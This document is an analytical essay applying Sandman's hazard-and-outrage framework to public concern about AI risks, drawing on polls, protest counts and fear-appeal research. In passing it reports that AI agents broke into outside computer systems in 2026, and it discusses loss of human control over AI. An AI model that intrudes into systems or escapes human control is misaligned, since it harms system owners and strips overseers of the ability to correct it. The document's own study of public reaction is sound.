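Loss of control rates high on eight of the ten factors, chatbots used by children on five, and job loss and the data centre on three each. This count is crude, because neither Sandman's 2016 email nor his 1998 summary of the formula weights the factors, and dread alone might matter more than several others together.

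Even so, the data centre looks out of place at the bottom. Platformer, a technology newsletter, cites a May 2026 Gallup survey in which 71% of Americans opposed building a data centre in their area, compared with 53% for a nuclear power plant. It also reports that 833 organised groups now oppose data centres. Few of these people can think a data centre is more terrifying than extinction, but it is in a particular place, and its neighbours can usually object at a meeting. The factors describe how upsetting a risk is once people think about it, but not whether they think about it at all or can act on their feelings if they do.

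The line between an outrage factor and a hazard is also less clear for job loss than the table implies. *Identification and control of potential occupational safety and health hazards*, a review of research on AI's dangers to workers, found that the most common concern was job loss and labour-market disruption, followed by work stress and then threats to workers' autonomy and voice. Specialists in workplace safety treat lacking control and a voice as a harm in itself, whereas Sandman lists it only as something that makes a risk more upsetting.

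### How people rate AI on these features

The recent studies closest to Sandman's list mostly cover AI products or AI in general, not loss of control. *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence* (Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 300 Italian workers, about half of them in information technology. The workers rated how risky seven digital hazards were, including malware, phishing and generative AI. They also rated each hazard on dread (including whether its effects were controllable, fatal and voluntarily accepted) and on how new and poorly understood it was.

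Generative AI scored high on dread and was the least familiar of the seven hazards. Yet the workers rated it and ordinary internet browsing as the least risky.

The questionnaire may explain this apparent puzzle for Sandman. It defined generative AI as tools, such as ChatGPT, that produce text, images or video, so participants were probably thinking of something they used at work. Workers who dreaded a hazard more also rated it riskier, but finding it unfamiliar made little difference, which is harder to reconcile with his list. If the same is true of AI catastrophe, its strangeness adds less to outrage than Sandman would expect.

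*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) surveyed 1,100 people in Germany about 71 things that AI might do within a decade, and each person rated a random 15. Participants saw the most risk in AI that criminals misuse, that supervises people's private lives or that determines warfare. They saw the least in AI with a sense of humour. In the three cases rated riskiest, somebody else controls the technology and uses it on people who have not agreed to it, which fits Sandman's factors. But the study did not ask about control or consent, and these are also the more harmful uses.

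Researchers sometimes assume that people find AI uncontrollable instead of asking them. For example, *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026), which draws on a national sample of Americans, assumes that AI is highly novel and that people see it as hard to control.

Even specialists disagree about whether people can always just turn off a badly behaved AI. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, 41% of those less familiar with "scalable oversight" agreed that they can, compared with 15% of those who knew the term. Scalable oversight refers to methods for supervising AI systems whose work is too difficult for people to check unaided. Learning about this problem may make AI seem harder to control, or people who already doubt that AI can always be turned off may be more likely to study the problem.

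### The puzzle of the calm public

The risk of losing control of AI is catastrophic, exotic, imposed on everyone and controlled by a few companies, so Sandman's list predicts that it will upset people a great deal. His consulting work supports this prediction, because clients who hired him to work on unlikely catastrophes usually wanted him to calm people, such as the neighbours of a chlorine tank that might explode.

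Yet AI catastrophe seems to worry people less than smaller harms do. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the US and the UK. According to DIZH, the digitalisation initiative of Zurich's universities, participants were more concerned about immediate risks, such as job loss and discrimination, than about AI threatening humanity.

In his 2016 email, Sandman discusses the same puzzle for mass extinction in general. He thinks extinction ought to cause more outrage than car crashes because it is more catastrophic, more exotic and more memorable. Memorability is doubtful for AI, since no takeover has happened. He also describes five obstacles that keep people from taking precautions, and adds that a technology's benefits can make people unwilling to consider its risks. He mentions AI by name only when discussing futility and benefits.

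Sandman does not seem to have returned to the subject. His website lists his writings, talks and interviews from 2018 to May 2026, most of them about COVID and other infectious diseases, and no title mentions AI. Other people have applied his formula to AI. For example, CSCE's *Public perception of AI is a signal, but are we paying attention*, an article for communication professionals, advises organisations to manage how people perceive AI as well as the risks of introducing it.

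### Denial and futility

Denial means refusing to consider a risk because the fear or guilt it causes is hard to bear. Sandman gives the example of women so terrified of breast cancer that they do not check for lumps. He also thinks many people underestimated the chance of nuclear war during the Cold War because they could not stand to think about it.

Extinction by AI is awful enough to cause denial. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) lists avoiding thoughts about death among the barriers that keep people from engaging with warnings of extinction. But denial is hard to demonstrate, because people who cannot bear to think about AI may give pollsters the same answer as people who have never bothered to.

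People also have to be frightened before they can be in denial. In 2016 most people had probably come across the idea of an AI takeover only in films, so apathy is the simpler explanation for their calm. After several years of public warnings, more people have heard something that could frighten them, so denial may be a bigger obstacle now than when Sandman wrote.

Futility is easier to recognise. Any driver can list ways to avoid a crash, but Sandman points out that most people can't list ways to prevent an AI takeover. Some doubt efficacy (they think nothing can be done), while others doubt self-efficacy (they think they can do nothing themselves). He adds that people who can think of useful steps often expect short-term self-interest, government stalemate or international competition to block those steps. All three are common reasons to doubt that anyone will slow the race to build more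 powerful AI.

This obstacle has weakened for people who oppose data centres. Data Center Watch, which tracks the opposition, estimates that opponents delayed or blocked at least 75 US projects worth $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to Platformer. Residents who stop a project learn that they can defeat something the AI industry wants, but this does not teach them how to prevent loss of control, because a company can build the data centre in another county and train the same system there.

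### Responsibility and the prophet of doom

Sandman argues that no one is responsible for preventing extinction in the way a driver is responsible for not crashing, because some extinction events would be nobody's fault and others would be everybody's. People who already have plenty of problems see no reason to take on this one.

Only a few companies are building the most advanced AI, whereas an asteroid would be nobody's fault and billions of people share the blame for climate change. Ordinary people may feel no duty to prevent an AI catastrophe, which is an obstacle to taking precautions, but they can still be outraged because they have somebody to be angry with. Sandman originally had in mind the anger people feel at a factory they suspect of poisoning them, and an AI company can provoke the same kind of anger. This anger became easier to provoke after 2016, as the companies and their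 chief executives became famous.

Sandman also thinks an extinction event can seem too unlikely to worry about. People tend to give unlikely catastrophes more attention than the odds justify, but once the chance seems small enough, they treat it as zero. They may also associate warnings of extinction with a man in a dirty robe carrying a sign that says the world is ending.

Of the five obstacles, this one has probably weakened most. The people giving the warning now include Hinton and Bengio, who are hard to mistake for doomsday cranks. The median AI researcher gave a 5% chance in 2023, which most people would not round down to zero if a doctor quoted it before an operation.

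Across the 71 topics in the German study, participants' ratings of how likely a development was had no significant relation to their ratings of how risky it was. This is some further evidence that people do not dismiss an AI risk just because they doubt it will happen. However, participants may have been rating how bad each development would be if it did happen, in which case the study provides little evidence about whether a small probability reassures them.

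### Unwelcome precautions and welcome benefits

People may dislike the precautions more than the risk. In the mid-1980s Sandman campaigned for a freeze on nuclear weapons. Many in his audience agreed that the arms race could end in catastrophe, but they were more afraid of Soviet domination if the United States stopped competing. The same fear, now about China, is a common objection to slowing AI development.

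Sandman thinks dislike of the precautions also affects what people believe about the risk. Climate campaigners ask people to give up their cars and some of their comforts, which gives them a motive to doubt that the danger is serious. People who already favour strict regulation and dislike consumerism find it easy to believe that the danger is serious.

So far, AI precautions require less of the public. Limits on how companies train their most powerful systems would not change most people's habits, so people have less reason to convince themselves that the risk is small. That could change as people come to depend on AI at work, because precautions might then mean giving up tools like ChatGPT, which did not exist in 2016.

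Sandman writes that AI's "many tantalizing soon-to-be-achieved benefits" make people not want to consider the risk of a takeover. He compares genetically modified food, which offered shoppers little and alarmed many of them, with genetically modified insulin, which diabetics use gratefully without worrying about how it was made. In his view, people convinced of a technology's benefits have a motive to decide its risks are low.

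The German ratings show the pattern he describes. Participants tended to see the uses of AI they considered riskier as less useful, with a correlation of −0.52 between perceived risk and perceived benefit. Perceived benefit also had more influence than perceived risk on whether they viewed a use favourably. *The impact of risk perception on perceived benefits of generative artificial intelligence* similarly reports that university students who worried more about the accuracy of AI content saw less benefit in AI for emotional support, daily life and leisure.

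Neither result shows that the benefits keep people calm. We can't tell from a correlation whether people play down the risk because they like the benefit or doubt the benefit because they fear the risk, and some uses of AI really are both harmful and useless. On average, the German participants rated AI's benefits slightly below neutral and its risks well above neutral. Sandman's explanation probably fits enthusiastic users and investors better than the general public.

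### An old fear with a new object

Sandman thinks it is very hard to upset people about a risk they already know and accept, and much easier to attach a new danger to a fear they already have. Pregnant women worried about birth defects before they had heard of Zika, so warning them about the virus was not hard.

Fortune (2026) offers a similar explanation for why a warning of AI apocalypse by Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at the AI company Anthropic, spread so widely in September 2026. Coxon could draw on a backlash against AI that did not exist when Hinton resigned from Google and gave his warning in May 2023, before data centres became a political issue.

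If this is right, such warnings may have gained a new audience because people already angry about a local data centre became readier to believe the worst of the companies behind it, not because they became more convinced that extinction is likely. But Fortune compares only a handful of warnings, and the backlash was not the only change. AI agents had also broken into outside computer systems by then, so people could picture a machine out of control from real events rather than films.

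## How upset the public is about AI

Americans appear frightened of AI in some polls, but in others they rank different problems as more pressing. Much of the disagreement comes from treating four measures as one. Stated concern is whether people say a danger worries them when a pollster asks about it. Salience is how high they rank an issue among the problems they consider important. Emotion is what they feel, such as fear or anger, and it comes closest to Sandman's outrage. Action is what they do about it, such as signing a petition, joining a protest or changing their vote.

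Stated concern can be high while the other measures stay low, because people can tell a pollster they are concerned about AI without ranking it against the price of food, staying worried after the interview ends, or giving up an evening for a meeting.

### What people say when a pollster asks

Quinnipiac University published its national poll *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* on 30 September 2026, after the summer's break-ins by AI agents. In the poll, 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival".

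The wording makes it easy to agree. Nearly half of that 73% were only somewhat concerned, and someone who thinks the chance of extinction is one in a thousand can truthfully say they are concerned that AI "could potentially" cause it.

The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports on an Ipsos poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, published in October 2026. In the poll, 33% of Americans saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI. Many more saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems (73%), of many jobs disappearing (65%), of people losing the ability to make decisions without AI (62%) and of greater inequality (54%).

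A third of the country is still a lot of people. The median estimate among AI researchers was only 5%, though some of the people Ipsos surveyed may consider 5% a high risk.

Loss of control rates higher when pollsters ask about priorities. The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and only 8% too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. The two risks therefore rated about equally, but hardly anyone favours AI escaping human control, so agreeing that it's important to prevent this does not show much about how upset a person is.

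These pollsters all chose which dangers to ask about, whereas Pew Research Center let people name their own. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports Pew's survey of 5,023 American adults on 9–15 June 2025. According to New Space Economy's (2025) summary, 57% rated AI's risks to society as high, and Pew asked them why. The most common answer, from 27% of this group, was that AI would erode human abilities and connections. Another 18% mentioned inaccurate information, 17% loss of human control over the technology, 11% malicious uses such as scams, and 9% job loss.

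People brought up loss of control almost twice as often as job loss, a year before the summer incidents. This counts against the view that the public worries about jobs and leaves loss of control to specialists. But only about 10% of all adults (17% of 57%) raised it, and Pew's category probably includes concerns milder than an AI takeover.

Quinnipiac also asked people to choose between two concerns, and 52% chose humans using AI to do harm, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing harm. Both kinds of harm can be catastrophic, so this result doesn't show that people care more about small harms than large ones.

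Concern is also becoming partisan. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats considered the risks of AI very serious in a poll taken on 18–21 September, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. In the Ipsos poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. The parties agree much more on whether human control should be a government priority.

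### Concern in Britain

Concern is about as widespread in British polls. *UK Compass* reports a December 2025 survey, run by Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights with data from YouGov, in which 69% of adults were concerned about the future of AI and 19% were excited. The effective sample was 2,774 adults.

Respondents also rated how worried they were about 14 risks and how likely they thought each one was. They worried about losing their privacy and about AI replacing low-paid jobs, and expected both to happen. They also worried about risks involving children's safety, biological weapons and nuclear control, but thought these less likely. People can therefore be very worried about an outcome they think probably won't happen.

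Deltapoll surveyed 2,055 UK adults on 12–15 June 2026 for King's College London and Responsible AI UK, a research programme. Devlin, Stilgoe and colleagues (2026) report in *AI: the growing UK pushback* that attitudes to AI have become more negative over three years. Most respondents thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid AI even if they wanted to. In Sandman's terms, they see exposure to AI as coerced.

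Sandman expects familiarity to lower outrage, but its effect here is less obvious. Young British adults in Generation Z are more likely to use AI regularly and are very confident in their ability to use it, but Devlin and colleagues found that they see more risks than benefits. In *UK Compass*, by contrast, 31% of people who had used AI were excited about it, compared with 11% of those who had not. People who like AI are presumably more willing to try it, so this gap does not show that using AI makes people calmer.

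### Is concern rising?

Pew Research Center (2025) found that the share of Americans who had heard or read a lot about AI rose from 26% in December 2022 to 47% in June 2025.

Americans' expectations of AI have also worsened. In April 2025, Quinnipiac University Poll (2025) found that 44% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. By September 2026 the figure was 53%, but it had barely changed since March 2026, so the summer's incidents cannot explain most of the rise. Gallup (2026), working with Bentley University, found that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, back to about its 2023 level of 40%.

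Neither question was about catastrophe. To learn whether the incidents made people more afraid of losing control of AI, a pollster would need to have asked about that fear in the same words before and after the summer.

Two claims about the earlier trend contradict each other. Trippenbach and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that concern about loss of control was holding steady at around 60% of the population in various polls. People have since claimed online that the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that tries to raise public concern about AI, found a fall from 67% to 36% in two years. Both claims rely on the same Seismic survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland.

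The claimed fall looks wrong, or at least unsupported. Seismic did its fieldwork in June 2025, and a single round of interviews cannot measure a change over two years. The 67% would have to come from an older survey, quite possibly with a different question. Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), the press release that announced the findings, has no figure for loss of control. The 67% it does contain is the share of parents who would worry if their child developed a romantic relationship with an AI.

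Trippenbach and one of his co-authors also work at Seismic. Their paper argues that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public. A halving of concern would have been their best evidence, so they would hardly have left it out if Seismic had found it.

But the evidence that concern held "steady at 60%" is weak too. The paper relies on a British government survey from 2023 and Seismic's five-country survey from 2025. Different questions put to different populations can produce similar percentages by accident, just as two American polls taken within weeks of each other produced 73% and 33%. We can safely conclude only that many people expressed concern about losing control of AI in both years, and that nobody has shown whether their number rose or fell.

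### Low on the list of problems

People show much less concern about AI when they have to compare it with other problems. Trippenbach and colleagues report that people in Seismic's survey ranked the use of AI as less important than war, climate change, mental health, unemployment and other problems. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that existential risk came last among the AI concerns in Seismic's poll in every demographic group.

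This ranking is consistent with the high figures for stated concern, because a person can be concerned about twenty problems but can name only three as their top three. If Sandman is right that outrage mostly moves from one object to another, people also have to become less outraged about something else for AI to make the list.

One objection is that "AI" is the wrong item to rank. *UK Compass* argues that people meet AI through prices, hiring tools and medical appointments without necessarily calling it AI. Someone who names unemployment as the country's biggest problem may be thinking partly of automation. This is a good reason to think surveys understate the salience of job loss from AI. It is a much weaker reason to think they understate the salience of loss of control, because few of the ordinary problems on a pollster's list would reflect that worry.

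Many people may not have existential risk from AI in mind. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that works to raise awareness of such dangers, estimates in *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* (2026) that about a third of Americans are aware of it. If that is roughly right, many of the 73% who told Quinnipiac they were concerned about human survival had given the danger little thought before they were asked.

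Seismic's ranking is from June 2025, so it cannot show how important AI became to the public after the 2026 incidents. Data centres, at least, have become a prominent issue in major races before the November midterms, according to the Associated Press story on its September poll, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), in the Los Angeles Times.

### Fear and anger

Pollsters ask about concern far more often than about feelings. Seismic did ask whether AI made people hopeful about the future, and about a third were hopeful, a third were fearful and the rest were in between. In *UK Compass*, 55% of the concerned group described themselves as "much more" concerned than excited, which is about 38% of all adults. These figures suggest that a large minority feel strongly and most of the rest are uneasy.

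There is less evidence about anger, although the conditions for it are present. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 45% had none. In Britain, 68% believed AI would mainly benefit the wealthiest households and corporations. Sandman would expect such distrust and unfairness to make people angry, but a person can believe the rich will get most of the benefit without being angry about it.

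In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who, according to Transformer, had written online about existential risk from AI. Many people on Reddit and Instagram cheered the attack. Transformer interprets their posts as a sign of widespread frustration, and cites an NBC News poll in which voters viewed AI more negatively, on balance, than ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. The poll is better evidence of public opinion than the posts, because people who post about an attack are not a representative sample, but it doesn't show that the public approves of the attack.

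People can fear AI without feeling able to do anything about it. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom the Associated Press interviewed for its September poll, worried mainly that self-driving trucks would take his job, but he also brought up *The Terminator*. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said. A pollster would record him as concerned about both risks. He lacks efficacy, though, so making him more frightened would not give him anything to do.

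### Marches, petitions and votes

Protests against advanced AI have been small. According to Transformer, a March 2026 protest called Stop the AI Race drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, a city with a long history of demonstrations. PauseAI, a group that wants to halt the development of the most powerful systems, reportedly had about 300 people at its largest protest, in London in February 2026.

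Opponents of data centres have achieved far more. One petition against a proposed data centre in Pennsylvania reportedly collected more than 1,800 signatures. Platformer counted 833 organised groups, and an estimated 75 projects were delayed or blocked in three months, which suggests that the petition was not an isolated case.

Comparing 300 marchers with 1,800 signatures is unfair because signing a petition takes a minute and marching takes most of a day. It would be fairer to compare the petition's signatures with those on the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, which called for a pause in AI development, and turnout at the London protest with turnout at a council hearing about a data centre.

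Even comparable figures would reflect more than outrage, because two equally upset groups could behave very differently. Residents fighting a data centre live near one another, know when the council will vote and have a realistic chance of winning. People who fear that humans will lose control of AI have no local hearing to attend, and may stay at home because a march seems pointless.

Still, the number of groups is harder to explain away than the petition. People in hundreds of places have organised against data centres, and persisted long enough to stop some of them. There is no organised opposition on that scale over loss of control of AI. A politician who judges public concern by letters and full meeting halls will notice the opposition to data centres first, whatever people feel in private.

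People also oppose data centres outside their own communities. In the October Ipsos poll, about two-thirds of Americans opposed building new ones anywhere in the country, and even more opposed building them in their own communities. An earlier Gallup poll found 71% opposed to one in their area. If people objected only to noise and power bills, opposition to building them anywhere in the country should be much lower than opposition to building them locally.

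Voting is harder to interpret. *UK Compass* reports that people leaving the governing Labour Party were markedly more concerned about AI than those who stayed. But people unhappy with the government may be gloomier about many things, including AI, and the report does not claim that AI is the only reason they left. In the United States, it isn't obvious which party a worried voter should choose. Labow reports that 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither.

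People can also act as consumers. Devlin and colleagues found Britons deliberately limiting their use of AI tools, and concluded that a lack of skill did not fully explain it. Protest counts leave out these people, who give up benefits of the tools because of their doubts.

### Where the four risks belong on Sandman's map

Sandman has not placed any of these risks himself. The placements below are editorial judgements based on the polling and rough views of each hazard.

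| Risk | Hazard | Outrage | Place on the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | High if the chance is anywhere near 1% per decade, but nobody can measure it | Wide concern, strong in perhaps a third of people, with low salience and little action | Precaution advocacy for most people, crisis communication for the frightened minority |
| Job loss | Serious, but rarely deadly, and its size is disputed | Wide concern, with little organised action | Near the middle, in Sandman's "sweet spot" |
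| Chatbots used by children | Grave for some children, but the total harm is unknown | Strong, especially among parents | High outrage, with the task depending on the hazard |
| Data centre near one's home | Low in deaths, with real costs in noise and bills | Strong and organised | Outrage management |

Data centres fit their category least well, because residents who object to paying for somebody else's electricity are not misjudging the risk of death. If a company told them to calm down, it would probably make matters worse. Sandman would advise the company to address their grievance.

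The best sign of outrage about chatbots and children is what people searched for. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through several famous warnings about extinction, then rose in late August 2025 after news reports about suicides linked to AI. These searches were small actions, but people took them unprompted. The rise also fits Sandman's view that memorable victims upset people, although search figures jump with any big news story and the interest may not last.

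Job loss provokes less outrage than its poll numbers suggest. Trippenbach and colleagues report from focus groups that people care deeply about their jobs but rarely connect the danger to politics, and tend to see retraining as their own responsibility. A worker who blames herself for falling behind may be very worried without being angry at anyone.

The model's prediction was least accurate for loss of control. Loss of control rated far higher than the data centre on Sandman's outrage factors, but the data centre has produced a far larger movement, probably because people think about it more and can see something they can do about it.

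AI covers more than one case on Sandman's map, so advice to "raise outrage about AI" or to "calm people down about AI" is too vague to follow. The four risks differ much more in what people do about them than in how concerned people say they are. Many people worry about loss of control, but most of them only mildly, which is more than apathy and much less than the outrage over data centres.

### What would change the placing

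The most direct evidence against this conclusion would come from a survey that asked the same people to rate their fear and anger about all four risks on the same scale. If they were as afraid and angry about loss of control as about data centres, the difference in action would come from opportunity and efficacy, and outrage about AI might be a single case after all. Pew's open-ended answers and the AP-NORC priorities both slightly support this possibility.

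Evidence about motives could also overturn it. The groups fighting data centres talk about power, water and noise, but opposition to data centres across the whole country suggests that some people dislike what the buildings are for. If surveys showed that many active opponents had joined because they feared AI itself, part of the outrage in the bottom row of the table would belong in the top one.

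Greater salience would also move loss of control to the high-outrage side of the map. This would happen if a large share of people named it as one of the country's biggest problems without a pollster suggesting it, or if candidates won or lost votes because of their positions on the most powerful AI systems. The people warning about it would then have to switch from precaution advocacy to crisis communication.

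## How warnings raise outrage and where they fail

Many people are only mildly worried about losing control of AI, so warning them calls for precaution advocacy. Sandman recommends that communicators first find out why people are not reacting, then decide what they want people to do, then look for something people already care about, and write the message last.

### Finding out why people are not reacting

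In *When People Are “Under-Reacting” to Risk* (2004), Sandman gives workplace safety staff eleven questions to ask when employees seem to take a danger too lightly. He advises them to rule out the earlier questions before moving on to the later ones. He wrote the list for factories and offices, so the applications to AI here are not his.

The first items on the list are reasons the diagnosis may be wrong. Employees may be more worried than they admit, or too terrified to let themselves feel their fear, or the safety officer may be overrating the risk. Making the risk sound worse doesn't help in any of these cases. People who warn about AI should take these possibilities seriously, since many experts think the hazard is small and most Americans already tell pollsters they are concerned.

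Sandman then asks whether engineering could eliminate the problem. If management can stop emitting toxic fumes, he considers arguing with workers about respirators a weak and even unethical substitute. The question is awkward for an AI company that warns the public about its own systems, because the company, unlike the public, can make them safer or delay them.

The next four questions are about knowledge and skill. People may be ignorant of the risk, which Sandman's clients assume far too often, or misinformed about it, which is harder to correct. He advises communicators to acknowledge that a mistaken belief is reasonable before explaining why it is wrong. For example, someone who thinks a machine must become conscious before it can be dangerous has probably seen that happen in several films, which makes the belief understandable.

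People may also not know how to protect themselves, or may know how but doubt that they can. Someone worried about radon can buy a test kit. There is nothing to buy for loss of control of AI, and almost every precaution against it is political, so people need to know what to ask for and whom to ask.

Some people are busy and need reminding. Others have a reason to avoid thinking about the danger. For employees, Sandman's list of reasons includes "it can't happen", "it can't be prevented", "I'm terrified" and "my friends would laugh at me". All four keep people equally silent, but evidence of danger helps only with the first.

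Sandman's ninth question is about raising outrage, and he suggests choosing the three or four outrage factors that a campaign can most effectively trigger. His tenth question is whether people could become outraged at whoever creates or tolerates the risk. He says homeowners are more likely to test for radon if they have first demanded that the local school test its classrooms. The tenth question suits AI better than anything else on the list, because other people control the precautions.

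Warnings can also try to reduce people's outrage at the precaution itself, which Sandman considers as powerful as increasing their outrage at the risk. Someone who thinks that limits on AI would let China take the lead needs an answer to that objection more than another description of the danger.

### Working back from a goal

In the 1970s Sandman began teaching a sequence for designing warnings, which he calls GAAMM (goals, audiences, appeals, media and messengers, messages). Sandman (2015), in *Strategic Safety Communication*, says that communicators should have their goals, audiences and appeals on paper before they start drafting a presentation.

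Warnings are usually meant to change behaviour or policy. When a client wanted an awareness campaign on climate change, Sandman asked what would happen if everybody became aware and nobody cared. The same question applies to many warnings about AI.

A warning's goal determines its audience. When the people with the power to act are uninterested, it can be easier to mobilise someone who has influence over them. Early seatbelt and recycling campaigns, for example, targeted children, who then pestered their parents.

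Sandman considers appeals the core of the method. An appeal is a need, attitude or emotion the audience already has that the communicator can connect to the goal. It need not be the communicator's own reason for pursuing the goal. Parents who doubt vaccines may respond to fairness toward a neighbour's child who cannot have them, and workers who resist safety lectures may wear a hardhat because it shows their job is dangerous. Vaccine opponents can use the method too, and Sandman thinks talk of parental freedom serves them better than arguments about side effects.

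The audience and the appeal then determine who should speak and where. The message should be short, because an apathetic audience gives it perhaps 15 seconds. The communicator should test it on a few typical people, even if there is no money for proper research.

Sandman argues that activists and journalists amplify outrage but cannot create it, and that they fail when they pick an issue that does not bother people. If he is right, campaigners who warn about loss of control of AI depend on worries that people already have, such as distrust of AI companies.

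### The radon experiment

Sandman and the psychologist Neil Weinstein spent about a decade studying how to persuade people to test their homes for radon. They told officials, who had feared panic, to expect apathy instead. Stating the risk more forcefully was not enough to overcome this apathy. In a 1991 study, Weinstein, Sandman and Roberts sent some householders general advice to test and others specific information about high radon levels in their area. The two groups did not differ in how many test kits they ordered.

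Weinstein's Precaution Adoption Process Model could explain such failures. *A Model of the Precaution Adoption Process* (Weinstein and Sandman, 1992) describes distinct stages that people pass through. They start out unaware of an issue, then know of it without feeling involved, and then try to decide what to do. Some decide not to act. Others reach a stage where they have decided to act but have not yet done so, then act, and finally keep up the precaution if it needs repeating.

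According to the model, the obstacle changes from stage to stage. *Predictors of Home Radon Testing and Implications for Testing Promotion Programs* (1993), using data from 3,329 people, found that knowing about radon, and knowing others who were concerned or had tested, best predicted whether someone had thought about testing. Among people who had thought about it, the decision to test was most closely related to how likely they thought a radon problem was in their own home.

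Those are correlations. Weinstein, Lyon and colleagues (1998) tested the claim directly in *Experimental Evidence for Stages of Health Behavior Change*, with 1,897 homeowners in Columbus, Ohio. The homeowners all watched an introductory video about radon and answered a questionnaire, which identified those who were undecided about testing and those who had decided to test but had not yet done so.

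The researchers then randomly assigned people to receive different material by mail. One group received a version that stressed the danger. According to the University of Pennsylvania, its five-minute video showed real local houses with high radon levels, included statements from a homeowner and a city health official, and refuted common myths. A second group received a version that said little about danger and made testing look easy. A third group received both versions, and a control group received neither.

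| Stage at the start, and what counted as progress | Neither | Danger | How to test | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided: moved at least one stage closer to testing | 19% | 42% | 36% | 55% |
| Decided to test: ordered a test kit | 8% | 10% | 33% | 36% |

Hearing more about the danger had almost no effect on people who had already decided, while practical help quadrupled their orders. Among the undecided, the danger video more than doubled the share who progressed. The stages overlap somewhat, since practical help also led many undecided people to progress, perhaps because people are more likely to choose a precaution that looks easy.

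By analogy with radon testing, someone who already wants limits on advanced AI needs to know when to call a senator and at what number. Another account of how machines might take over won't help them. One weakness of the analogy is that a radon kit is cheap and gives a result, whereas someone who calls a senator may never learn whether the call helped.

### How well fear works

A fear appeal is a message meant to persuade people by describing the harm they will suffer if they ignore it. Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about whether such messages can be too frightening. In a 1953 experiment, Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach gave ninth-grade pupils lectures on dental hygiene, and the most threatening lecture was less effective than a much milder one. Textbook writers concluded that moderate fear works best.

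Later research did not support this. In *Scared stiff* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 1986), Sandman and JoAnn Valenti cite two reviews from the early 1980s in which scarier messages had more effect. But they point out that nearly all the experiments used people who were calm to begin with, and that for ethical reasons nobody had tried to terrify them. It is also hard to scare people in a laboratory, where the correlation between the fear in a message and the fear in its audience was only 0.36.

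Kim Witte developed the extended parallel process model to explain when fear helps. As *Generating Effective Risk Messages* describes it, people judge a threat by how severe it is and how susceptible they are to it. They ignore the message if the threat seems slight, but if it seems serious, they consider whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out. If they believe both, they try to control the danger. Otherwise they try to control their fear, for instance by avoiding the subject or deciding that the warning is exaggerated.

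The largest meta-analysis of fear appeals, Tannenbaum and colleagues' *Appealing to Fear* (2015), combined 248 samples totalling more than 27,000 people. Fear appeals had an average effect of 0.29 standard deviations on attitudes, intentions and behaviour, so the average person who saw one scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group. The effect was about twice as large when the message told people that they could do something effective. Fear appeals without such a statement still helped a little, and the researchers found no conditions in which fear appeals backfired.

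Peters, Ruiter and Kok reached a less encouraging conclusion in *Threatening Communication* (2013). They included only experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and measured behaviour. In those experiments, a greater threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high. Few experiments met these criteria, so the result is less certain than the strict criteria suggest. But it is based on what people did, whereas much of the evidence in the larger analysis is based on what people say they think or intend.

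This disagreement matters for AI because a bare warning of extinction combines an extreme threat with almost no efficacy. Such a warning should still do a little good according to Tannenbaum and colleagues' evidence, but should drive people away according to Witte's model. Neither body of research closely matches the AI case, since most of the experiments concern things people can do for their own health, such as getting a vaccination or a cancer test.

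Climate change is a closer comparison. In *Addressing Climate Change with Behavioral Science* (2024), Vlasceanu and colleagues tested 11 kinds of message on about 59,000 people in 63 countries. A message designed to cause negative emotions raised people's willingness to share climate information on social media the most, by about 12 percentage points. None of the 11 got people to do more of a tedious task that earned money for planting trees, and several made them do less. Campaigners who judge a frightening message by how widely it spreads could easily overestimate how much it gets people to act.

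### The seesaw

Sandman uses the term "risk communication seesaw" for how people respond when they are torn between how awful a catastrophe would be and how unlikely it is. He says they raise whichever side the speaker neglects. If the speaker stresses how terrible it would be, they reply that it will never happen, and if the speaker says it will probably never happen, they reply that it would be terrible.

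To move ambivalent people toward one view, a communicator should emphasize the opposite one. To alarm them, Sandman recommends saying, "Even though it's really awful, look how unlikely it is." To calm them, the communicator reverses the two halves and stresses how awful the risk is. The advice applies only to ambivalent people, because people with no opinion tend to accept the emphasis they hear and people with firm opinions keep them.

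According to this theory, campaigners who insist that AI will almost certainly kill everyone make ambivalent listeners more sceptical. An executive who says that a catastrophe is very unlikely but would be the worst event in history is using, perhaps unintentionally, the version of the warning that calms listeners.

Sandman supports the seesaw with his experience as a consultant and reports no experiment on it in the email. It is also risky to use, because a communicator who mistakes an uninformed audience for an ambivalent one will reassure people by telling them how unlikely the danger is. Many people have given AI extinction little thought, so this mistake would be easy to make. The advice does make it easier to be candid about a low probability, which an honest speaker should mention anyway.

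### Alarm that fades or moves elsewhere

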